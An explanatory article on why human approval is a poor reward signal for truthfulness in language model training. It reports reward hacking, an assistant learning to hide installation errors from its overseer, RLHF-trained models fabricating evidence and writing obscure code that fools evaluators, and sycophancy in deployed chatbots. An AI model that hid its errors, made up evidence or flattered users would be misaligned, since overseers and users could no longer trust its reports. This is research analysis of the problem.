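# Measuring truthfulness at scale for AI reward functions, and why human approval is a poor substitute

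## How a reward function is built, and what truthfulness means

A large language model produces text piece by piece, choosing a likely continuation of what came before. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, most of it from the internet. The model can then continue almost any passage, but it may respond to a question about the capital of France with a question about the capital of Germany. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a reward function gives each answer a numerical score, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy.

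The reward for an arithmetic problem is easy to compute, because a program can compare the answer with the known result and return 1 or 0. No program can check an answer about a drug's side effects or the causes of a war this way. For such questions, developers reward approval because they can collect it. Approval is the judgment of a person or another model that an answer is good, and that judgment can be wrong. Measuring truthfulness at scale means finding a better measure than approval that is cheap enough to use on the hundreds of thousands of answers in a training run.

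### From comparisons to a score

The usual way to turn approval into a number is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the recipe used for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, and later recipes build on it. The recipe starts with a model that has already learned to imitate answers written by contractors, and three steps follow.

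For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt from best to worst. A ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36, so 33,000 prompts yielded many times that number of comparisons. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) says comparisons are preferred to marks because people give marks inconsistently. Comparisons are noisy too. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin-flipping. When helpfulness to the user conflicted with truthfulness or harmlessness, Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first during training. They asked the contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations.

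A reward model learns to predict the comparisons. It is a second language model, altered so that it reads a prompt *x* and an answer *y* and outputs a single score *r(x, y)*. The link between scores and human choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes in this form:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

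The probability that a judge prefers the first answer depends only on how far its score exceeds the second's. The function σ converts this difference into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model so that it assigns the highest possible probability to the choices people actually made.

This formula has no term for truth. If both answers to a question are false, the contractor still ranks one above the other, and the reward model learns to give that one the higher score. The score also has no natural zero that could separate true from false, because adding the same constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Lambert notes that the chosen answer in the data is often not correct, only better than the alternatives shown.

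The policy then trains against the reward model. It receives fresh prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT), writes answers, and shifts towards whatever the reward model scores highly. The quantity it maximises is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average predicted score. The second is a penalty for drift. The KL divergence measures how far the probabilities that the policy π assigns to possible answers have moved from those of its starting point, π<sub>ref</sub>, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Without the penalty, training can push the policy toward odd text that the reward model overrates. But the penalty depends only on distance from the starting model, so a false answer that the starting model was already likely to give gets no extra penalty.

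### AI judges and automatic checkers

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model, rather than a person, reads the two answers and picks one. The rest of the pipeline can stay the same. Anthropic introduced the term in 2022 with Constitutional AI, a method in which the judging model works from a written list of principles. RLAIF is attractive largely because it is cheaper. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, and an AI comparison under a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data is noisier but less biased than AI data. Bias is probably worse for a reward function, because random errors tend to cancel out over many comparisons, while a policy can learn to exploit an error that the judge makes every time.

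Some developers give the AI judge a rubric, a checklist specific to the prompt, instead of having it simply choose between answers. A rubric can include factual accuracy but cover it only briefly. Lambert reproduces a ten-item rubric for a request that a museum curator suggest five obscure ancient artifacts. Its items cover the number of artifacts, the variety of cultures and the sense of intrigue. Only one item mentions accuracy, and it also covers organisation and coherence.

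Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) goes further and drops the comparisons altogether. A program checks the output using an answer key, a software test or a proof checker, and the result is the reward. Lambert and his coworkers coined the name in 2024 for Tülu 3, an openly documented model, where this stage used only about 10,000 prompts. The Chinese company DeepSeek then made the method famous with its R1 model. The reward measures correctness to the extent that the checker is sound, but only for tasks that have a checker. R1's final training stage, for example, combined verifiable rewards on reasoning problems with preference-based reward models for general requests.

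### Three rewards

The word "reward" can thus refer to different quantities. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives each its own symbol for an experiment on the gaps between them. *R\** is what the developer wants, such as the correctness of the answer. *R*<sup>human</sup> is what a human judge says about the answer, typically one person with limited time. *R*<sup>train</sup> is the cheap automatic substitute that the policy trains on, usually a reward model. A fluent, well-argued, false answer can score high on the last two and zero on *R\**.

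Better reward models do not close that gap. Ouyang and colleagues' reward model predicted human choices about 72% of the time for contractors whose rankings it was trained on and 70% of the time for new contractors. The contractors agreed with one another only 73% of the time, so the model predicted a contractor's choice about as well as another contractor would have. *R*<sup>train</sup> was therefore close to *R*<sup>human</sup>. Neither these results nor more comparisons from the same people would show how close either was to *R\**.

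Wen and colleagues rule out the obvious remedy, training on *R\** itself, as too expensive, because establishing correctness usually takes experts without time limits, often several per item. One of their two test sets is a collection of reading-comprehension questions on passages of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments). Three to five people determined the right choice for each question, reading for as long as they liked. The judges standing in for ordinary raters had three minutes per answer, or ten if the answer was a computer program.

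A rough calculation illustrates the scale. Its figures are assumptions, except for the number of prompts and the two time limits. If the policy writes eight answers to each of InstructGPT's 31,000 prompts, there are 248,000 answers to grade.

| Who checks each answer | Minutes per answer | Total hours | Working years (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater, short limit | 3 | 12,400 | 6 |
| One rater, longer limit | 10 | 41,300 | 21 |
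| Three experts, 30 minutes each | 90 | 372,000 | 186 |

At $50 an hour, the experts would cost $18.6 million for a single run. Training would also have to stop and wait for new verdicts after every update, because the policy changes and writes new answers. A reward model avoids both problems, since people supply their comparisons once and it can then score any number of answers. Post-training has grown a great deal since 2022, so the figures for a run today would probably be much higher than those in the table.

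So developers train on the stand-in, which is then subject to Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes the target. In reinforcement learning, the result is usually called reward hacking, where a model raises the measured reward by exploiting its errors instead of doing what it was meant to measure.

### Truthful, honest, accurate, calibrated

If *R\** should be "truth", that could still mean several things. Suppose someone asks a model when Marie Curie won her two Nobel Prizes, and it replies, "Physics in 1903 and, I'm 90% sure, chemistry in 1910." She won the chemistry prize in 1911.

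The reply's accuracy, the share of the question it gets right, is one half. It also falls short on truthfulness, which means stating what is true and avoiding what is false, although the hedge makes the lapse a mild one. Honesty means stating what one believes, so whether the reply is honest depends on the model's internal state, which the words do not show. The reply is honest but mistaken if that state favours 1910, and dishonest if the model has 1911 stored and produces 1910 anyway. Calibration can only be measured across many replies, by gathering the claims the model makes at 90% confidence and counting how many are true. If nine in ten are, the model is well calibrated at that level, and 1910 is one of the misses.

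The model could instead reply, "Physics in 1903; I don't know the year of the chemistry prize." It then abstains on half the question. Accuracy is still one half, but the reply no longer contains a falsehood about Curie. If the model does have the date, however, "I don't know" is a falsehood about the model. Unlike a reward for accuracy alone, a reward for truthfulness scores the two replies differently.

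*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), a study of standards for AI speech, puts these relations into logical form. A system is truthful if it states only what is true, honest if it states only what it believes, and undeluded if it believes only what is true. An honest and undeluded system is therefore truthful, but an honest system can still state falsehoods if its beliefs are false. A system that has no beliefs and says nothing trivially meets all three conditions, so Evans and colleagues want developers to raise both the probability that what a system states is true and the probability that it will state a truth when someone asks for it.

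Honesty is hard to build into a reward because that requires knowing what the model believes. Ouyang and colleagues wanted InstructGPT to be honest, but they found no way to infer the beliefs of what they called "a big black box", so they measured truthfulness instead. They counted how often the model made up information in tasks where the prompt supplied everything it needed, and they ran TruthfulQA, a question set that tests for false answers. They said these measures captured only a small part of what truthfulness means.

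### The standard of negligent falsehoods

The people enforcing a rule against all falsehoods do not always know what is false, and the system may have had no means of knowing either. Evans and colleagues therefore propose that AI systems avoid *negligent falsehoods*, statements that are "unacceptably likely to be false" and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such. The acceptable level of risk can vary with the subject, and the standard can rise as the technology improves. Whether a statement is negligent depends on the information the system had and what AI of its time can understand, not on why the system made it.

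That last feature makes the standard easier to apply than a ban on lying. Human lying involves disbelieving a statement and intending to deceive, and it is unclear whether today's systems do either. Even if they do, a developer who wanted a system free to lie could build one that nobody can interpret. Evans and colleagues also describe a company spokesperson who sincerely repeats something her colleagues know to be false. The company has misled the public although she has not lied, and a network of interacting AI systems could do the same with no identifiable liar. Enforcing only honesty would also leave a loophole, because a policy trained with rewards for both honesty and some useful falsehood can satisfy both by coming to believe the falsehood. Checking the statement against the world catches all of these cases.

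Many statements have no settled truth value to check against. *Truthful AI* gives the example of how minimum wages affect employment, where informed people disagree. It proposes treating a flat assertion as negligent but allowing a suitably hedged one that mentions the disagreement. People also disagree about who should make such rulings.

Hilton (2022), in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*, adopted the avoidance of negligent falsehoods as a research goal at OpenAI. He reasoned that a negligent falsehood is one the model could have avoided, so it shows a failure of the training objective rather than a lack of ability. As an indicative target, he suggested that 99.9% of a model's unhedged claims in ordinary use should be free of negligent falsehood. He conceded that it is often easier to tell whether a statement is false than whether it is negligent, and he was content in practice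 to count falsehoods that are plausibly negligent.

A standard that is easier to assess than lying may still take a lot of work to assess. To judge a statement negligent, someone must establish how likely it is to be true and what a contemporary system could have worked out from the information it had. A rater with three minutes can't do either with any confidence, so a reward based on this standard would take as much work to evaluate as *R\**.

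## Why a human rating does not measure truth

A policy can raise its ratings without becoming any more accurate. Some simple arithmetic shows how.

### Two ways to raise approval

Suppose a judge accepts or rejects each answer. Let *p* be the share of the policy's answers that are correct, *s* the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and *f* the false acceptance rate, which is the share of false answers that the judge accepts. Correct answers that the judge accepts make up *p* × *s* of the total, and false answers that the judge accepts make up (1 − *p*) × *f*, so

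$$\text{approval} = p\,s + (1-p)\,f$$

RLHF collects comparisons instead of yes-or-no verdicts, but the same arithmetic holds if "accepting" an answer means preferring it to a fixed alternative. Rogan and Gladen used this relation in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to AI judges.

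A judge who accepts 80% of correct answers and 40% of false ones will approve 60 out of 100 answers if half are correct. If the false answers become more convincing and the judge accepts 65% of them, approval rises to 72.5%, although half the answers are still false. If the judge still accepted only 40% of false answers, the policy would need an accuracy of about 81% to reach the same approval.

The reward doesn't favour the accurate policy over the persuasive one, so training produces whichever is easier to learn. Raising accuracy from 50% to 81% may take knowledge or reasoning that the model doesn't have, while making false answers more convincing may only take a change of wording, such as dropping a hedge or adding a plausible detail.

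The formula is equivalent to approval = *f* + *p*(*s* − *f*), so one extra percentage point of accuracy adds *s* − *f* points of approval, or 0.4 in the example. One extra point of false acceptance adds 1 − *p*, or 0.5. On harder questions, where only 20% of answers are correct, a point of false acceptance adds 0.8, while a point of accuracy still adds 0.4. At 95% accuracy, a point of false acceptance adds only 0.05. The incentive to persuade raters is therefore strongest on the questions that the model most often gets wrong.

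It might seem that a developer could correct for this by measuring the judge's error rates and solving for *p*:

$$p = \frac{\text{approval} - f}{s - f}$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction for evaluations, with *s* and *f* estimated from a set of answers that people have already labelled. But reusing the estimates on another model assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on both models' answers, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) calls judge invariance. Each training update changes the model and may change *f* as well. In the example, a developer who still believed *f* was 40% would calculate an accuracy of 81% from the improved approval of 72.5%, when the true accuracy is 50%.

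### Judges who lack time or knowledge

Some false acceptances happen because a factual error usually takes some research to find. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked crowdworkers to mark ten kinds of error in 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by models. A separate group rated the same texts for overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less. The crowdworkers marking errors also agreed less about factual errors than about refusals, which anyone can see. Their agreement was 0.64 for factual errors and 0.94 for refusals, on an index where 1 is full agreement.

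These raters were paying attention. When the researchers inserted an answer written for a different prompt, the raters scored it below the answer beside it more than 97% of the time. But they probably lacked time, knowledge or a reason to look things up. Fatigue may add to the problem. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes auditing preference data for the effects of sustained strain on raters. Such strain could change what they reward, regardless of the answer's content.

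Raters can also be wrong when they have plenty of time. Suppose 70% of raters believe that the seasons come from changes in the Earth's distance from the Sun, the other 30% know that they come from the tilt of the Earth's axis, and each rater approves only answers that match their own belief. A policy that always gives the correct explanation then gets 30% approval (*s* = 0.3), while one that always repeats the myth gets 70% (*f* = 0.7).

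When raters share a misconception, collecting more ratings only measures its popularity more precisely. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analysed training with a judge who makes errors at fixed rates. It found that whether accuracy rises or falls depends on the sign of *s* − *f*, where *s* is the rate at which the judge approves correct answers and *f* is the rate at which the judge approves wrong ones. If the difference is negative, training makes correct answers rarer until they disappear. A judge can have a positive difference on average but a negative one on particular questions, and on those questions training reinforces wrong answers.

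### Evidence the judge cannot see

Even an expert with unlimited time can misjudge an answer if they can't see the relevant facts. For instance, a model that searches the web reads pages that the person rating its reply may never open. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyzes what RLHF does in this situation. It assumes that the rater sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers whichever course of events seems better on average under that belief.

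The main example is an assistant that installs software while a person reads the log. The assistant has installed a graphics driver and can now try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on graphics chips. The attempt fails half the time. The assistant can run the command normally, so that the log shows any error, or suppress error messages. If it suppresses them and the installation fails, the log looks the same as if the assistant had stopped after installing the driver. Stopping there is worth 1 point. Suppose the person thinks the two explanations are equally likely and considers a hidden failure 1 point worse than one shown in the log.

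| Outcome of the CUDA installation | True value | Value the person infers from the log |
|---|---|---|
| It succeeds | 11 | 11 |
| It fails and the log shows the error | −4 | −4 |
| It fails and the assistant hides the error | −5 | −2 |

The −2 is the average of 1 and −5. With normal logging, the assistant's work is worth 3.5 on average and appears to be worth that much. With errors suppressed, it is worth 3.0 but appears to be worth 4.5, so RLHF trains the assistant to hide its errors. Normal logging would earn more reward only if the person were more than 83% sure that a silent log concealed a failure. If the person attached no extra penalty to hiding, even strong suspicion would not be enough, because there would always be some chance that the assistant had stopped safely.

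Lang and colleagues generalise this with two quantities. The overestimation error is the average amount by which a policy's results look better than they are, counting only the cases where they do. The underestimation error is the average amount by which they look worse. If *J* is a policy's true average value and *J*<sub>obs</sub> its apparent average value, then

$$J_{\mathrm{obs}} - J = \text{overestimation error} - \text{underestimation error}$$

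With unlimited comparisons, RLHF selects the policy with the highest *J*<sub>obs</sub>. Suppose the truly best policy, the one with the highest *J*, has a lower *J*<sub>obs</sub> than the selected policy. Moving from the best policy to the selected one then raises *J*<sub>obs</sub> and lowers *J*, so the difference *J*<sub>obs</sub> − *J* on the left side of the equation grows. So the overestimation error must rise, the underestimation error must fall, or both.

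Lang and colleagues call the first result *deceptive inflation*, where the policy looks better than the best policy partly because the judge overestimates it by more. The definition does not require intent to deceive. They call the second *overjustification*, where the policy gives up real value to make its good work visible. In a companion example, the assistant fills the log with details the person would rather not read, because the person would otherwise doubt that the installation had happened. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations.

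If an answer is worth 1 when true and 0 when false, and the judge either accepts or rejects it, the overestimation error is the share of all answers that are false and accepted, (1 − *p*)*f*. The underestimation error is the share that are true and rejected, *p*(1 − *s*). In the earlier example these are 20% and 10%, and the 10-point difference is the gap between 60% approval and 50% accuracy.

Modelling the judge's blind spots helps only sometimes. Lang and colleagues gave the learning algorithm an exact description of what a simulated judge believed after seeing each log. The algorithm found the best policy in three of four test cases, though they thought one of those successes was luck. In the fourth case, which used the same failure rate and suspicion as the example above, the assistant still hid its errors. A successful installation produces the same log with or without the suppressing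 command, so the algorithm could not infer from the judge's choices how much each of these two outcomes was worth. The test environments were tiny and the judge was idealised, and no developer has an exact description of what a human rater believes.

### Tone, length and agreement

Judges also accept false answers because they like something else about them. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models sound authoritative or unsure, then compared the errors crowdworkers marked with those they found in their own careful check of a subset of the answers. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors in the assertive answers. They also marked more factual errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. This does not show that assertiveness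 raises quality ratings, since good answers may simply sound more confident, but that explanation does not as easily account for the errors crowdworkers missed.

Long answers that look scholarly can also mislead raters. Evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) treated dense answers with many references as better, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. The density also hid contradictions and factual errors.

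Agreement with the user has the same effect. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* summarises work by Sharma and colleagues, who found in existing preference data that people were more likely to prefer responses matching a user's views. Researchers call a model's tendency to tell users what they already think *sycophancy*. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) traces how the bias passes from raters to the policy. A reward model trained on biased comparisons can learn to score agreement more highly. To a first approximation, training then makes the policy more agreeable if the starting model's answers that endorse the user's belief have a higher average reward than its other answers. This can happen even when the bias in each comparison is small.

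Unlike a gap in a rater's knowledge, a preference for features such as a confident tone can affect ratings on any subject, because the policy can change those features in every answer.

### Truth and credibility

A critic of the negligent-falsehood standard that Evans and colleagues proposed distinguishes *truthful* AI, which makes only true statements, from *credible* AI, which rarely makes egregiously untrue ones. Developers want truthfulness, but certification can only establish that the assessors found no serious falsehood. The easiest way to pass is to satisfy the assessors, which may not be the same as telling the truth. A panel that rules on negligence is also a judge with its own *s* and *f*, so on this view the standard only moves the problem to the panel.

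A policy can also mislead people with true statements. Suppose someone who believes that herbal remedies never interfere with prescription drugs asks about St John's wort. The answer "It is a herbal remedy" is true, but it will lead them to conclude that St John's wort is safe to take with prescription drugs, when it interacts with many of them. An assessor who checks only whether the sentence is true will find nothing wrong, and training that penalises only false sentences may push a policy towards misleading people in this way. Grading the answer by its effect on the reader would catch the problem, but the assessor would need to know what the reader already believed.

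If nearly everyone, including the assessors, is attached to a false belief, the assessors will give a lower rating to a system that contradicts it. Since people also expect a system to be consistent, it may then have to state other falsehoods that support the first.

The critic is right that no process for certifying open-ended answers measures truth directly. A hurried crowdworker and a group of specialists with a week to investigate both judge what they find credible, but the specialists will usually accept far fewer false answers. The practical difference is the size of *f* and how easily a policy can raise it.

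### More careful raters

Hiring better judges and giving them more time does help. If careful raters accept 90% of correct answers and 10% of false ones, each extra point of accuracy adds 0.8 points of approval instead of 0.4, and it is harder for a policy to get false answers accepted. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), a study of healthcare chatbots, human raters strongly penalised factual errors, including subtle ones, that AI judges tended to overlook. The researchers described rater training as critical, but still saw a need for a separate rubric for experts to judge accuracy and safety.

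Selecting raters does not guarantee careful work. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), which compared people and models at marking errors and other features in text, found that the quality of crowdworkers' annotations varied even when the workers had passed a qualification task. Hosking and colleagues expected that precise instructions, examples and trained, knowledgeable raters would only partly reduce the influence of first impressions. Careful rating also does little to correct beliefs that the whole group shares, and it cannot account for evidence that no rater can see. Lang and colleagues' judge weighs the visible evidence well, but the assistant still learns to hide its errors.

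The other reply is to train only on questions that raters know well. On such questions *f* is close to zero and *s* is close to one, so approval nearly equals accuracy. But all other questions then provide no training signal, including those about recent research, specialist problems, disputed subjects, and anything that depends on facts the rater can't see. People often want a model's help with these questions. Raters would also have to choose which questions they know well, and they would probably include some that they are confidently wrong about, such as the cause of the seasons.

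Developers would then have to hope that truthfulness learned on the easy questions carries over to the hard ones. It may, but they can't tell from the training data. A policy that outputs what is true and one that outputs what well-informed raters believe would give the same answers to every question in the set and earn the same reward. They would differ only on questions where the raters are ignorant or mistaken, which the developers have removed.

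### When approval is a good proxy

Approval still tracks accuracy closely when *f* is low. Raters can check whether the answer to a short factual question is right if they know the subject, whether a summary matches a page they have just read, or whether a reply followed a simple instruction.

Even a high *f* does limited damage if the policy cannot influence it. In Rad and colleagues' analysis, the accuracy *p* on a given prompt changes over training time *t* at the rate

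$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{s-f}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where η is the learning rate and σ is the spread of the rewards. As long as *s* is greater than *f* and the model sometimes gets the answer right, accuracy keeps rising towards 100%. The errors affect how fast it rises. In the example at the start of this section, *s* − *f* is 0.4, so training would still lead to correct answers if *f* stayed at 40%.

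Experiments with deliberately unreliable checkers roughly support this. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a model learned to write programs while the checker wrongly rejected 5% of correct ones. When the checker also accepted 50% of wrong programs at random, the model's peak average score on the real tests was 0.878, compared with 0.892 when it accepted 5%. Each figure comes from a single run. However, *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites one model that collapsed when the checker reversed its verdicts on 30% of questions.

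Errors that follow a pattern are far more dangerous than random ones. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment on arithmetic tasks in which the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker. The policy did not exploit a similar loophole that worked only half the time. Inconsistent raters may therefore do less harm than raters who all favor confident prose.

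The share of wrong answers a judge accepts, *f*, can also depend on which model wrote them. One AI verifier in the survey, which worked without a reference answer, accepted 32% of wrong answers from weak models and 83% of those from strong models.

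## What happened when models were trained on approval

In 2024, Wen and colleagues tested whether training on approval makes false answers more convincing. Their models had about 7 billion parameters, which is tiny by today's standards. The experiment is still useful as history because people judged answers the models gave before and after training, on tasks where the researchers already knew which answers were right.

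### Reading questions and short programs

In the reading task, Meta's Llama-2-7B received a passage, a question and two possible answers, and had to choose one and argue for it. In the programming task, DeepSeek-Coder-7B wrote Python programs for algorithmic problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test supplied with the problem, 34 on average. Both models went through the usual imitation stage before reinforcement learning.

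For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on arguments about this kind of question and a general one trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for the programming task, so they based that reward on a pilot study, in which evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. A program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests in the dataset. This substitute agreed with human verdicts almost as well as the evaluators agreed with one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

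Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then judged the reading answers within the three-minute limit. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs within the ten-minute limit and could run them on their own inputs. Both groups worked on 250 questions. They earned more for correct judgments, never saw the same question twice and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after reinforcement learning.

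| Training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False acceptance rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy barely changed in any of the three runs. After the run with the task-specific reward model, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of the answers, which is worse than chance. A change in which questions the model got wrong can't explain the rise in false acceptance, because Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions that both versions got wrong. The evaluators didn't put in less effort either. They used the full three minutes for both versions of the reading model, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's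 programs than on the initial model's (558 seconds against 540).

The evaluators' written reasons give some idea of what had changed. Both versions of the reading model made up evidence, but the trained model's evidence supported the answer it was defending, while the initial model's was sometimes irrelevant or even supported the other answer. In one argument about open-access journals, the trained model made up economic statistics, which the evaluator gave as a reason for agreeing. It also picked out real sentences from the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, and it was less likely to switch from defending one answer to defending the other.

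The programming model was rewarded for passing easy tests, and it got better at writing wrong programs that passed the evaluators' own tests, which it had never seen. Its wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators gave up reading them and relied on tests. In one example, the initial model's wrong program passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests, while the trained model's passed only 26.8%. The evaluator could find the mistake in the initial model's program because its layout was clear, but the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator tried.

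For comparison, Wen and colleagues trained the same models on true correctness and had people judge answers to 160 of the questions. This time accuracy rose, while approval rose only slightly or even fell. False acceptance rose much less than under the approval-based rewards. The reading model's explanations were often unconvincing, since the reward did not depend on their quality, and many evaluators chose "not sure". So the choice of reward matters, because reinforcement learning does not make errors persuasive by itself.

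### The missing passages

However, the reading results have a serious problem. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the experiment's code and found that it cut the passages to a few hundred tokens before giving them to the policy. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to assess whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to answer the question, and it rated about 86–88% of them as insufficient. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, but no passage at all.

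The policy therefore had little chance of finding the right answer, and the reward model could not identify it. When Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment nearly unchanged, reward again rose while accuracy stagnated or fell. They also found that the trained policy chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then gave both models the full passages. Llama 2 has a limit of 4,096 tokens, so they replaced it with the newer Llama 3.1. They also had the policy reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% under the general reward model, whereas it had stayed at around 50% in the original experiment.

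In their rerun, Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, and they retrained only one of the three setups. They attribute the whole effect to the missing passages, but their own results don't quite support that. When they cut the passages again and kept the new model and prompts, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. The change of model or prompt must therefore have mattered too. Their definition of reward hacking is also stricter than the original finding requires, since Wen's evaluators approved more answers while accuracy stayed the same.

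Wen's team told the critics that the limited information was part of the design, because human raters with little time can't check a long document either. That describes many raters, but the 2024 paper presents its pipeline as standard and does not mention that the policy and the reward model lacked the passages. Having a policy that can't see the evidence is also different from having a rater who can't.

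Together, the two sets of results fit the earlier point that training produces whatever is easiest to learn. With most of the passage missing, the policy couldn't become more accurate, so it could only improve its argument, whereas accuracy increased its reward when the passage was present. The original reading experiment is therefore decent evidence about questions that neither the policy nor the judge can answer, but poor evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models more misleading on questions they could get right.

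The programming result is more reliable. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, which is a smaller defect, but a 384-token limit on the output may also have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Chandna and colleagues measured an initial accuracy of about 35%. With 65% of programs wrong, the formula in the previous section implies that an 18-point rise in false acceptance would add about 12 points of approval, most of the 14 that Wen and colleagues observed. No one has yet shown how that figure would change without the cuts. The evaluators also had similar levels of skill and gave only verdicts of right or wrong, so stronger programmers or more detailed feedback might have produced a different result.

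### Flattery in deployed models

Chandna and colleagues say that training on feedback can mislead people, and that it already has in commercial products, where the feedback came from users instead of paid annotators. The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew the update in April 2025, a few days after releasing it, because users had complained that the chatbot praised any idea they put to it, including plainly harmful ones. OpenAI admitted that it had relied too heavily on users' momentary likes and dislikes when it trained the update, according to *AI models no longer invent references but flatter more and more* (Gubailovsky, 2026), an article in the Russian magazine *TechInsider*.

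A user who clicks "like" has even less time to judge an answer than Wen's evaluators had, and the answer is often about the user's own plan or opinion, so agreeing with the user is an easy way to get a like. The episode shows that this problem can pass a large company's checks and reach the public. It wasn't a controlled experiment, though. The explanation comes from the company, and nobody outside it could train the same update without the likes and dislikes to see whether the flattery went away. The complaints were also about praise, so they are weak evidence of whether the model made more false statements.

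In a study published in *Science* in March 2026, Cheng and colleagues measured sycophancy by comparing 11 models, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, with people giving advice on personal matters. According to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when those actions involved deception, harm to others or breaking the law. News reports word this figure as a relative increase, so if people endorsed 40 actions in 100, models would have endorsed about 60. According to a summary on the news aggregator daily.dev, models endorsed harmful or illegal behaviour 47% of the time.

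The study's results on its 2,405 human participants matter more for reward functions. A single conversation with a flattering model made people up to 28% less willing to apologise or try to resolve a conflict. It also made them more convinced that they were right, yet they rated the flattering model as more trustworthy. If a developer had used those ratings as a reward, training would have favoured the model that left people worse at judging their own behaviour. The Decoder reports that it made no difference when the researchers gave the answers a neutral, machine-like tone or told participants that an AI had written them. The effect seems to come from the endorsement itself, so a reward that penalised only a gushing style would probably not prevent it.

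Sycophancy may also create a feedback loop. The researchers, quoted in Futurism, warn that it can "undermine users' capacity for self-correction". A user who has just become more certain of being right will probably judge the next answer on the same subject less well.

But a quarrel between flatmates has no established correct answer, so Cheng and colleagues compared the models' responses with other people's judgments, which are also a form of approval. Their figures show that models side with the user more than people do, but not that the models are wrong more often. Comparing finished products also can't reveal whether the habit came from the ratings, the models' initial training text, or instructions that the companies added later.

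### Which weaknesses have faded

A snapshot of 11 models also can't show whether the problem is getting better or worse. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend over the models' release dates and compared the effect the trend implied for September 2026 with the effect in the original paper. They classed a finding as expired if no more than a fifth of the original effect was left. Of the 50 findings, 22 had expired, 17 had weakened, eight persisted and three had grown stronger.

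The clearest improvement is that models invent fewer citations. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works it cited did not exist. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which rarely made up a reference, though some other models still invented them. Turner (2026), in a blog post also called *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, puts the rate for the best current models at or near zero.

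Gubailovsky's headline contrasts this improvement with growing flattery, but the effect that grew stronger was specifically praise that follows a preference the user has expressed. Six of the 11 findings on sycophancy and deception (55%) had expired, compared with 44% of findings in the study as a whole. One of the six was the tendency to abandon a correct answer when the user challenges it. The study therefore only partly supports the rule the headline suggests, that developers fix the errors people can check and leave approval-seeking alone.

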